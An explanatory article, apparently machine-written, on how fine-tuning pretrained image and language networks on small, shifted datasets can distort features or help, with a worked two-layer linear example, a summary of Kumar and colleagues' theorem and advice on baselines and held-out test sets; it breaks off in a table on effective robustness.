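# Fine-tuning large pretrained networks on small, shifted datasets: when it distorts features and when it helps

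## Pretrained networks, fine-tuning and two kinds of shift

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been pretrained, meaning trained at length on a large, broad dataset. Most people who need a specialised model lack the labelled data and computing power to train a large network from scratch, so they start from a pretrained one. Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, call this the standard paradigm for language models, and it is also the usual approach in image recognition and robotics. The fine-tuning dataset is often small, such as a hospital's annotated tissue images or fifty recorded demonstrations of a robot wiping a whiteboard. It also tends to differ from both the pretraining data and the data on which the finished model will be used. Under those conditions, fine-tuning can improve a model a great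 deal, but it can also make the model do worse on new data than the same network with its weights frozen.

### Backbone, features and head

Suppose a mapping agency wants to sort satellite images of Africa by land use, with 62 categories such as hospital, road bridge and shopping mall. It has 3,000 labelled images, all from North America.

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds numbers using adjustable values called weights. Training repeatedly computes a loss, a number that measures the error on the training examples, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An image classifier can be split into a backbone and a head. The backbone is every layer except the last, and it turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head is the last layer, and it holds one list of weights per category. A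 category's score is the weighted sum of the features, w_c · g(x), where g(x) stands for the features of image x and w_c for the weights of category c. The network predicts the category with the highest score.

ResNet-50, a standard image network of moderate size, has about 23.5 million weights in its backbone and produces 2,048 features per image. A head for the agency's 62 categories needs 62 × 2,048 weights, roughly 127,000, or about half a percent of the number in the backbone. The backbone comes from pretraining. The pretraining categories, if there were any, rarely match the new ones, so the agency attaches a new head, whose weights usually start out random or at zero.

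The agency can then train in two basic ways. Linear probing trains only the head. The agency runs its 3,000 images through the frozen backbone once, stores the 3,000 feature vectors, and fits the head to them with logistic regression. This calculation is quick, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. But linear probing cannot separate clinics from schools if no weighted sum of the existing features does.

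Full fine-tuning updates every weight, backbone and head together, on the same images and with the same loss. This can reshape the features to suit the task. But with 23.5 million weights and 3,000 examples, a vast range of weight settings fit the training images perfectly, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, point out that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in the starting weights. They also studied LP-FT, which runs linear probing first and then full fine-tuning, starting from the head that probing produced.

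Language models have the same two parts. The backbone computes a vector from the text so far, and the head turns it into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce example answers.

### CLIP and the zero-shot model

A third option is to use the pretrained model without any training on the task. This is called a zero-shot model. With a language model, this means writing an instruction. It is less obvious how to do this with an image backbone, because its features alone are not linked to class names.

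CLIP made it possible for images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, both producing vectors of the same length. In each step, they took a batch of N image–text pairs, compared every image with every text, and adjusted both encoders so that the vectors of the N true pairs pointed in more similar directions and those of the N² − N false pairs in less similar ones. With N at 32,768, each step covered about a billion combinations.

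The agency can therefore build a head from text. It writes a short description of each category ("a satellite photo of a hospital"), runs the 62 descriptions through the text encoder, and uses the resulting 62 vectors as the head's weights. This requires no labelled images. The agency can also use the image encoder as a backbone and train from there, with either this head or a new one. Much of the research on fine-tuning under shift starts from CLIP, often from the version ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Backbones pretrained on images alone have no text encoder, so they have no zero-shot classifier of this kind. For them, a linear probe is the closest equivalent to using the model as it comes.

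### The shift from pretraining and the shift at test time

The agency's 3,000 images can differ from the pretraining data (the shift from pretraining) and from the images the agency will use the model on (the shift at test time).

Web photographs and satellite images are a clear case of the first kind of shift. *DINOv3* (2025) lists object texture, sensor noise and viewpoint among their differences. It describes a family of image networks with one version trained on web images and another trained with nearly identical settings on 493 million satellite images. For satellite tasks, starting from the satellite version should reduce the shift from pretraining. Whether it also yields better features for a given task has to be tested for each backbone, as Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026) do in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*.

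The test-time shift is between continents, which differ in their roofs, road surfaces, vegetation and settlement patterns. The two kinds of shift vary independently, so the same 3,000 images can fall into any of four situations.

| Pretraining data | Model used in North America | Model used in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | Shift from pretraining only | Both shifts |
| Satellite images from all continents | Neither | Shift at test time only |

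People use the phrase "small out-of-distribution dataset" for three of the four cells, and usage varies in published work too. Kumar and colleagues apply the term only to test data, which they call in-distribution (ID) if it is drawn like the fine-tuning data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is drawn differently. By that convention, pencil sketches are in-distribution for a model fine-tuned on sketches, even if it was pretrained on photographs. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, also apply "OOD" to the fine-tuning set. They fine-tune on one unusual dataset and test on several others, which involves both shifts at once. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, have a separate name for each stage at which a shift can occur, and use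 "multiple loci" for studies with shifts at more than one. Most of the 449 language-processing papers they reviewed looked at a single stage.

The two shifts call for opposite choices about the backbone. A large shift from pretraining is a reason to update it, since features learned from ordinary photographs may not distinguish a clinic from a school in satellite images. A large shift at test time is a reason to update it less, since the updates are based only on North American images. Kumar and colleagues used a backbone trained on satellite images for their satellite experiment, and remarked that they would expect fine-tuning to compare better if the backbone had been trained on ordinary photographs. In the top right cell of the table both reasons apply, so the agency has to test which choice works better.

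Shifts also differ in what changes. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, African hospitals look different from the air, but the correct label is still "hospital". In a label shift, as Hupkes and colleagues use the term, the correct label for an input changes. Their example is the sentence "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Good features don't protect against this kind of shift, because the same input now needs a different output.

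Shifts also differ in whether the new kind of data is missing from the fine-tuning set or merely rare in it. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) write each data distribution as a mixture of domains, P = Σ q_d P_d, where a domain d might be a hospital or a region and q_d is its share. If Africa's share is zero in fine-tuning, the problem is what they call domain generalisation. If 60 of the 3,000 images are African, it is a subpopulation shift, and the agency can use those images, even if only to check its results.

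The shift from pretraining, unlike the other kind, is often impossible for anyone but the developer to measure, because many pretraining collections are not public. Hupkes and colleagues found that a growing share of papers assumed a shift without verifying it.

### The image datasets that recur

ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers have built many shifted versions of it. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process at a later date. ObjectNet varies the viewpoint, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ImageNet-A gathers photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing contain ImageNet's own pictures altered by computer. In ImageNet-C, the alterations are noise, blur and similar damage.

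Functional Map of the World (FMoW) is a real dataset that resembles the agency's problem. It contains satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use, with the year and region of each. Researchers use two splits of it, which are easy to confuse. Koh and colleagues train on images from before 2013, test on images from 2016 onwards, and score the model on its worst region. Kumar and colleagues train on about 20,000 images from North America and test on Africa and Europe.

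Living-17 comes from *BREEDS* (2020), which groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones. It covers 17 kinds of animal with four classes each, and the training set and shifted test set contain different classes of each kind. For bears, a model trains on black bears and sloth bears and is tested on brown bears and polar bears.

Camelyon17 consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether a patch contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a split with 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and shifted test patches from another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes most of the variation to differences in how hospitals stain their slides.

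These training sets range from tens of thousands of images to over a million, so results from training on all the images are more direct evidence about shift than about having little data. They may not carry over to a dataset of 300 examples.

### Three questions about a fine-tuned model

What a model gains or loses from fine-tuning depends on what it is tested on. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tune robot models on roughly 50 to 100 demonstrations of a new task. They then test the robot on that task with the objects, camera positions and lighting of the demonstrations; on the same task with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and camera angles; and on other tasks the pretrained model could already do. For the agency, the equivalents are new North American images, African images, and the pretrained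 model's other abilities, such as recognising objects in ordinary photographs.

Each test has a typical failure. Overfitting means fitting the fine-tuning examples in ways that fail on new examples from the same distribution. Feature distortion happens when fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the fine-tuning data but barely changes those of other inputs, so that one head no longer fits both. Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the pretrained model had. These failures often occur together, but any of them can occur alone.

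Linear probing can overfit, but it leaves the backbone's features unchanged, so anything that worked on top of them before still works. For example, 3,000 images spread over 62 categories come to about 48 each. If most of the 48 hospital images happen to date from winter, the head can learn to treat snow as a sign of a hospital, and it will then fail on North American hospitals in July.

If the agency instead fine-tunes every weight on 300,000 North American images, chance patterns like the snow average out, and the classifier does well on new North American images. But the backbone has changed only in response to those images. In the pure case, the features of African scenes hardly change while the head is fitted to the altered North American features, so the classifier fails in Africa even though it has not overfit. This failure can also occur without forgetting. An older head that detects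 ships on open sea, whose inputs are unlike anything in the fine-tuning set, receives almost the same features as before and performs almost as well.

In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) documented that fine-tuning can make a classifier less accurate on some categories without damaging its features. They took classifiers that already covered a full set of categories and fine-tuned them on only some of these. The classifiers then assigned most images of the absent categories to one of the categories used in fine-tuning. Their features still distinguished the absent categories from one another, often better than before. The errors arose because scores for the fine-tuned categories had risen relative to the rest, and adding one constant to the score of every absent category recovered much of the lost accuracy.

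So poor accuracy in Africa might come from distortion, overfitting, different local labelling rules, or images that are harder to classify. The first check is to train a linear probe on the frozen backbone and test it on the same African images. If the probe does just as badly, fine-tuning is probably not the cause.

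## Why fine-tuning can distort good features

Suppose the mapping agency runs that check, and the linear probe beats the fully fine-tuned network on African images. Both models started from the same backbone and trained on the same 3,000 images, so updating the backbone probably caused the difference. Kumar and colleagues proved that such updates can hurt performance even when the pretrained features are perfect and every label is correct. Their proof concerns a very simple network, and an example with three weights is enough to show the mechanism.

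### A network with two linear layers

The network computes a single number, f(x) = vᵀBx. The input x is a column of d numbers, the backbone B is a k × d matrix, and the head v is a column of k weights, one for each of the features Bx.

Let r_i = f(x_i) − y_i be the error on training example i, with input x_i and target y_i. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, and its gradients are

- for the head: 2 Σ r_i Bx_i
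- for the backbone: 2 Σ r_i v x_iᵀ

Linear probing uses only the head's gradient, while full fine-tuning also uses the backbone's. Every row of the matrix v x_iᵀ in the backbone's gradient is a multiple of the training input x_i, so each update adds only multiples of the training inputs to the rows of B. This changes the features Bu of an input u by multiples of x_iᵀu. If u is orthogonal to every training input, these are all zero, so its features keep their pretrained values however long training runs.

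That would be harmless if the head also stayed fixed, but the same head is applied to all inputs. As it adapts to the changed features of the training inputs, it also multiplies the unchanged features of u. The damage depends on how far the backbone moves while the head is changing, and a conservation law links these two changes. In the limit of infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow, the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant throughout training.

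The law is easy to check with a single feature, where the head v is one number and BBᵀ is the sum of the squared backbone weights. The gradients give v² and BBᵀ the same rate of change, −4v Σ r_i Bx_i, so their difference stays constant. A head that starts near zero therefore cannot grow unless the backbone grows too, and the backbone can grow only in directions spanned by the training inputs.

### One training example, worked through

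Suppose the input has two numbers and the backbone has one feature, so that B = (b₁, b₂) and v is a single number. The correct output is 0.6 times the first input number plus 0.8 times the second, which we write as true features (0.6, 0.8) and a true head of 1. Pretraining has found these features exactly. The fine-tuning set has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 0.6. The model is then tested on the input (0, 1), for which the correct output is 0.8.

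Linear probing keeps B = (0.6, 0.8) fixed and fits v so that 0.6v = 0.6. This gives v = 1 and a prediction of 0.8 on the unseen input, which is correct.

Full fine-tuning starts from the same backbone and a new head, v = 0. The prediction on the training input is v·b₁, so the gradient is 2b₁(v·b₁ − 0.6) for v, 2v(v·b₁ − 0.6) for b₁, and zero for b₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises v to 0.072 but does not change b₁, because v is still zero when the gradient for b₁ is computed. The second step raises v to 0.139 and b₁ to 0.608. Both weights then increase until their product reaches 0.6.

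The conservation law determines the final values of v and b₁. Since b₂ never changes, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value, 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. Substituting b₁² = v² + 0.36 into v²b₁² = 0.36 gives v⁴ + 0.36v² − 0.36 = 0, whose positive solution is v² ≈ 0.446. So v ends near 0.67 and b₁ near 0.90. The prediction on the training input is correct, at 0.6, but the prediction on the unseen input is 0.67 × 0.8, or about 0.53.

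| | v | b₁ | Prediction on (1, 0); target 0.6 | Prediction on (0, 1); correct answer 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, start | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, on the way | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning, end | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Linear probe | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Fine-tuning increased b₁ by half, so a head of two thirds was enough to fit the training input. Scaling all the features equally does no harm, but fine-tuning scaled only b₁. If b₂ had also grown by half, to 1.2, the smaller head would have been right everywhere.

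Stopping early makes the prediction on the unseen input worse, because that prediction is 0.8v and v rises throughout training towards 0.67. Training longer does not help either, because the gradients vanish once the model fits its one example.

The outcome depends on where the head starts. If it starts at v = 1, the value that probing finds, the error is already zero and training changes nothing, which is the reasoning behind LP-FT. If the head starts too large, the prediction errs in the other direction. From v = 2, training ends near v = 1.93 and b₁ = 0.31, and the prediction on the unseen input is 1.55.

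### Slightly wrong features

Real pretrained features are never perfect. Suppose pretraining had found (0.5, 0.866), which points seven degrees away from the true (0.6, 0.8). To fit the training example, the probe needs v = 1.2, and it predicts 1.04 on the unseen input, an error of +0.24. Full fine-tuning keeps v² − b₁² at −0.25, ends near v = 0.70 and b₁ = 0.86, and predicts 0.60, an error of −0.20. Fine-tuning has the smaller error here because the pretrained features give too much weight to the second input number, and distortion reduces that weight.

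If pretraining errs in the opposite direction, the two errors add up. With features (0.7, 0.714), the probe is off by −0.19 and fine-tuning by −0.35. In this example, fine-tuning beats the probe only if the features err in the right direction and by more than about six degrees. With real networks the true features are unknown, so nobody can tell in advance which case applies. Feature quality did matter in an experiment by Kumar and colleagues. When they replaced the backbone in their Living-17 comparison with one whose ImageNet accuracy was ten points lower, full fine-tuning beat probing on the shifted images as well.

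### The general theorem

For any number of inputs and features, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning on shifted data. Their Theorem 3.3 holds at every moment of training:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

L_ood is the average squared error on shifted inputs, and w⋆ is the true rule written as one list of input weights, (0.6, 0.8) in the example. The other quantities have these roles:

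- **σ_min(Σ)** is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the average of xxᵀ over the shifted inputs. It measures how much these inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. If it is zero, the formula gives no information, although a version of the result survives as long as the shifted inputs cover more than k directions absent from the training data.
- **cos θ** measures how much of what the features respond to lies outside the training data. Each direction that the features respond to has a part outside the span of the training inputs, meaning outside the set of all their weighted sums. The smallest such part, for directions of length one, is cos θ. In the example it is 0.8.
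- **φ** measures how badly the starting head matches the true one, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|, where v₀ is the starting head and v⋆ the true head. It is 1 for a head that starts at zero in the example, and 0 for the probe's head.
- **ε** is the distance between the pretrained and the true features. It enters with a minus sign because the two kinds of error can cancel, as they did with (0.5, 0.866).
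- **k**, the number of features, weakens the bound as it grows.

With shifted inputs that vary equally in both directions, the bound for the worked example is 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. The actual error falls towards 0.27 during training but never below it. Because the theorem gives only a lower bound, a small φ does not guarantee a small error. A head that starts at −1 also has φ = 0, but training then ends at v = −1 and b₁ = −0.6, and the model predicts −0.8 on the unseen input.

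The proof generalises a dilemma in the example. For the model to be right on (0, 1), where the feature stays at 0.8, the head would have to reach 1. But by the conservation law, b₁² would then be 1.36, and the model would predict 1.17 on the training input, where the target is 0.6. A head that starts far from the true one therefore leaves the model wrong either inside the training span or outside it.

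As the pretrained features approach the true ones, the ratio of probing's OOD loss to fine-tuning's goes to zero. Fine-tuning has the lower loss in-distribution if the pretrained features are slightly wrong and the training data vary in more than k directions. No choice of the k head weights then fits all the data, but fine-tuning can also adjust the backbone to fit them.

All of this rests on several assumptions:

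- Both layers are linear, and training minimises squared error in infinitely small steps from a random or zero head.
- One set of features and one true rule serve both the training inputs and the shifted inputs. This excludes label shift.
- Pretraining came close to finding those features. This is plausible if the pretraining data covered both kinds of input, as when a backbone has already seen satellite images of Africa.
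- The training inputs leave at least k directions of the input space uncovered, and the shifted inputs extend into the uncovered part.

The last assumption matters for small datasets because a few examples leave many directions uncovered even without any shift. Kumar and colleagues note in their slides on the paper that the bound also applies to ordinary test data when there are very few training examples. Distortion could therefore lower the agency's accuracy on new North American images too. This fits a 2019 result that Kumar and colleagues cite, in which probing could beat fine-tuning with very little data, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class.

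### Checks on real networks

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on deep networks. If feature distortion causes fine-tuning's poor OOD accuracy, stopping early should not fix it. They therefore chose each method's settings using the OOD test data itself, an advantage no one has in practice. These settings included the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning and the regularisation strength for probing. Fine-tuning still did worse, averaging 61.3% accuracy over ten shifted test sets, compared with 67.1% for probing. When they used ID data to choose the settings instead, the averages were 59.3% and 66.2%.

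The satellite image dataset FMoW, which matters to the agency, is an exception to the average result. Choosing settings on OOD data raised fine-tuning's OOD accuracy there from 32.0% to 40.2%, above probing's 37.1%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features for this dataset were not very good, since even ID accuracy was only 56.5%, and the theorem guarantees little when the features are poor.

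They also measured how far the features move, using the Euclidean distance between each held-out image's features before and after fine-tuning. On Living-17 the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images, each with an uncertainty of about 0.0001. After LP-FT the distances were about twenty times smaller. Across five datasets and both methods, ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was again FMoW, where full fine-tuning moved the OOD features about 15% further than the ID ones.

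This evidence is weaker than the early-stopping result. In the linear model, features outside the training span do not move at all, but on Living-17 the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID features (0.0167 versus 0.0188). This small gap is unsurprising, since polar bears and black bears look alike in many ways and an update made for one also affects the other. Distance also does not show whether a change was harmful, because scaling all features equally would move them far without causing errors.

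### Does the mechanism carry over to nonlinear networks?

In their slides, Kumar and colleagues listed deep nonlinear networks and classification as open questions. Work from 2025 and 2026 has answered parts of them.

The conservation law also holds beyond linear networks. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) derived such laws for the building blocks of modern networks, including attention layers and layers with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Adding a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, leaves the laws unchanged. Under stochastic gradient descent, which takes finite steps on small batches, the laws hold approximately, with an error that shrinks as the square of the step size.

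Adam, a common optimiser for fine-tuning, behaves differently because it rescales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In a simplified version, every weight moves at the same speed, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. For two-layer linear networks under this rule, Marcotte and colleagues found no conservation law except when each layer is a single number. The worked example reduces to this single-number case because only v and b₁ move. Both grow by equal amounts, so b₁ − v stays at 0.6 and training ends near v = 0.53 and b₁ = 1.13. The prediction on the unseen input is then 0.42, further from 0.8 than before.

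Sign-based updates also change features outside the training span, which would otherwise stay fixed. With a training input of (1, 0.1), simplified Adam moves b₁ and b₂ by the same amount, so the features of an input perpendicular to the training input change too. Kumar and colleagues' proof therefore does not cover networks trained with Adam, although the example suggests that Adam can distort features just as badly.

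*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a case in which the pretrained features are good but incomplete. The inputs are random lists of 500 numbers, and the target combines 21 hidden ReLU units. The pretrained network already has 20 of these units exactly right, plus a spare unit with weights near zero. It must learn the missing unit from 4,000 examples. The test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

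Linear probing could not get below a certain error because no head can make up for a missing feature. Full fine-tuning fitted the training data almost perfectly, but it damaged the 20 good units from the start, and its test error rose. LP-FT did well at first but then worsened too, ending with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. Training the hidden layer a thousand times more slowly than the head worked much better. The network learned the missing unit and barely changed the others, though it needed many more passes through the data.

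Linear probing fails to protect the features here because it finds the wrong head. With one unit missing, the best head compensates by giving the other units slightly too much weight, about 4% too much in an idealised version with 20 orthogonal units. Once full fine-tuning begins to learn the missing unit, those weights have to shrink, and the good units change with them. Kumar and colleagues proved that linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) is harmless only for perfect features, where the probe already finds the right head and nothing needs to change.

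A small distortion was enough to measurably raise the test error. After full fine-tuning and LP-FT, the weights of the old units still had a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with their true values, an angle of about four degrees. The linear theorem does not predict this increase, because 4,000 random inputs span all 500 input dimensions. However, 4,000 examples do not determine all 10,500 weights in the hidden layer.

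Boursier and Flammarion also proved that, in the limit where the hidden layer learns infinitely more slowly, the number of examples needed grows with the input dimension but not with the number of features already learned, whereas learning all the features from scratch takes a number that grows with both. The proof assumes orthogonal features and an input dimension much larger than the square of their number. They then ran an experiment with a network that had actually been pretrained, instead of one with 20 correct units set by hand. The methods ranked similarly, but good results took more data.

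Accuracy can also drop when the features move too little. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments on ResNets and a graph network where how long the head is initially trained determines how far the features later move. When they hardly move, the features of different classes still overlap, and the classifier confuses the classes.

### When the same coupling saves data

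The link between head and backbone can also help. The reason is easiest to see in a diagonal linear network, where each input x_j has its own pair of weights, u_j and v_j, and the prediction is Σ u_j v_j x_j. Gradient flow conserves u_j² − v_j² for each pair, and the product u_j v_j changes at a speed proportional to u_j² + v_j². Pairs that pretraining made large therefore move quickly, while pairs near zero hardly move, so fine-tuning at first fits the new data mainly with the inputs that mattered in pretraining.

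Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculated how much pretraining can reduce the data needed for fine-tuning. Suppose the target depends on s of the d inputs, and pretraining has identified all but m of them, with the correct signs and no irrelevant inputs included. If there is no noise, on the order of s + m log d examples are enough to recover the target exactly, compared with the usual s log(d/s) without pretraining. With 10,000 inputs, of which 50 matter and 5 are still missing, that is about 96 examples against 265, leaving out constant factors that the theory does not determine.

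When labels are noisy, training to the end also fits the noise. Declèves and colleagues showed that, with enough data and a strong enough signal, the network learns to use the missing inputs before it starts using irrelevant ones, and they derived a rule for stopping between these two points. Early stopping can therefore help with noisy labels, but it only made the results worse in the two-dimensional example, which has no noise.

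Whether fine-tuning reuses old features, refines them or ignores them also depends on the size of the weights before pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) identifies four regimes in diagonal networks. When the earlier layer starts with smaller weights than the later one, the network can both reuse and refine its features, which helps on tasks that need only some of them. The starting weights had the same influence in experiments with ResNets on small photographs and Transformers on modular arithmetic. The paper also points out that theories like that of Kumar and colleagues mostly concern dense linear networks with one output. Training favours the same solution in these networks whether or not the features change much, so such theories cannot show the four regimes.

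Someone who downloads a pretrained model cannot control how its layers were initialized, but can choose the size of the new head's initial weights. In the diagonal network, a large initial head makes the fine-tuned solution almost independent of pretraining, which is another reason to start with a small or well-chosen head.

### What remains unexplained

In the theory of Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning does harm because the head changes while the OOD features stay where they were. In real networks, the OOD features can also change a lot. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) compares features before and after fine-tuning with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 for identical features. In a model with especially poor OOD accuracy, fine-tuning had moved the deep features of ImageNet-A images far from their pretrained state, whereas stronger backbones kept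 a similarity of 0.9 or more. Moving the weak model's deepest layers partway back towards their pretrained state raised its OOD accuracy. So part of the damage seems to come from changes to the OOD features, which cannot happen in the theory's linear model for inputs outside the training span.

Full fine-tuning can also help one backbone and hurt another. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares it with probing for models of brain activity recorded from the scalp. Fine-tuning did worse than the frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. It lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, by an average of 5.1 points across all 24, and in one condition from 53.6% to 34.0%. It raised CBraMod's accuracy in 19 of 25 conditions, by 5.9 points on average. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion and the difference between the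 models to their pretraining objectives. Because it compares only probing and full fine-tuning, it is unclear whether a better starting head would have prevented the losses.

Fine-tuning on shifted data can also improve or worsen performance on the original data. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analysed a single attention layer that answers a question by looking up similar examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on new inputs kept strengthening the layer's attention to the right examples among the original inputs. Its attention to wrong examples could rise or fall, depending on how the original and new inputs were related, so the error on the original inputs sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

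One shortcut for studying large language models is to treat fine-tuning as a small change whose effects add up. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested this on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For each fact a model should keep, they tracked its margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. The approximation predicted how small weight changes affected these margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. Yet five preregistered predictions about which facts a model would forget failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one on which they had checked the approximation.

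## Baselines, held-out sets and measures to fix before training

Theory cannot yet predict whether a particular fine-tuning run will help, so the mapping agency has to test it. It should decide on the tests before it trains anything. If it uses the test set to choose settings, the measured accuracy of those settings will be too high. If it waits until after a dozen runs to choose a measure, it can easily pick the one that makes its favourite look best.

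### Baselines

The agency should first record how well the zero-shot model and a linear probe perform on every test set it will use later. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, report both for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, along with average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet.

| | ImageNet (%) | Five shifted versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
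| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Full fine-tuning gained almost ten points on ImageNet, but comparison with the baselines shows that the probe alone achieved most of that gain, and that the last point came with a four-point loss on the shifted images. Baselines can also be very low. The zero-shot model scored under 30% on satellite images and wildlife-camera photographs, two datasets closer to the agency's problem.

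For a language model, the zero-shot prompt should state the answer format, or the measured gain from fine-tuning will include the gain from learning the format alone. Checking the scoring code against a published number is also useful. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, did this before re-examining another group's experiments. Before fine-tuning, their model averaged 64.97% on a set of general tests, close to the 65.5% the other group had reported. They also avoided tasks on which the pretrained model was already near its ceiling, because a method can seem to preserve old abilities simply by learning very little.

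### Splitting the data

The agency needs separate test sets for new North American images, African images, and the abilities the model had before fine-tuning. If it splits the images at random, neighbouring blocks of one town will end up in both the training and test sets, and the model will score well by recognising roofs it has already seen. The agency should hold out whole towns instead. Similarly, a hospital network should hold out whole hospitals, a robotics group should hold out whole scenes, and anyone whose model will run for years should hold out the most recent period of data.

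Test sets for text can also overlap with training data, and the overlap is harder to see. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on American bar-exam questions and found 44 exact copies of training questions among 1,194 test questions. They removed these, but many of the remaining 1,150 were rewordings of training questions, so the accuracy they report reflects both recall and generalisation.

Choosing the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data) on ID validation images alone works badly for pretrained models that will be tested on shifted images. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for ten epochs at two learning rates, 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. The two models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on shifted images. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ added 5 points on ImageNet and lowered accuracy under shift by 8. They concluded that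 accuracy on the target data, here ImageNet, cannot by itself identify the settings that are best under shift. This is compatible with the finding that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well, because that finding holds across models trained only on the ID data. A pretrained model starts with additional robustness, and different settings destroy different amounts of it.

Stopping rules based on ID accuracy have a similar weakness. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small image networks to copy a pretrained network's attention maps and stopped each run once ID accuracy had been flat for 25 epochs. Runs that differed only in random seed stopped up to 145 epochs apart. These runs also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning under shift, but most of this gap closed in two of three runs when Ponnock let the training schedules finish.

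The agency needs two shifted sets, one for choosing settings and one to use only for the final report. If it has 300 labelled African images from Kenya, Ghana and Morocco, it can choose settings on Kenya and Ghana and report on Morocco. The robot study by Yadav and colleagues likewise tuned on one unseen scene. An agency without African labels can hold out the part of North America that looks least like the rest, though this is only a stand-in for the real shift.

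Joshi and colleagues used ToolUse, a dataset in which a model must pick the right software tool and fill in its arguments. Validation examples drawn from the 4,046 training examples did not reliably select good models for the released test set, which has a different distribution. That test set has only 97 items, too few to split, so they used all of it both to choose settings and to report results. Their absolute ToolUse scores are therefore somewhat optimistic, but they found that doing the same with their larger test sets did not change the qualitative conclusions.

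### Measuring robustness

A fine-tuned model may do better in Africa simply because it is a better classifier everywhere. To separate this from robustness, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness, the OOD accuracy beyond what a model's ID accuracy would predict:

ρ(f) = Acc_OOD(f) − β(Acc_ID(f))

The function β comes from reference models trained only on the ID data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) converts each reference model's ID and OOD accuracies to logits, where logit(p) = ln p − ln(1 − p), and fits a straight line that predicts the OOD logit from the ID logit. For a new model, the line gives the expected OOD logit, which is then converted back to an accuracy.

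Suppose the agency trains several networks from scratch and finds the line logit(Africa) = logit(North America) − 1. It then tests three models that start from the pretrained backbone, with these invented results in percent:

| | North America | Africa | Africa, expected | Effective robustness | Africa, change from probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 60 | 44 | 35.6 | +8.4 | |
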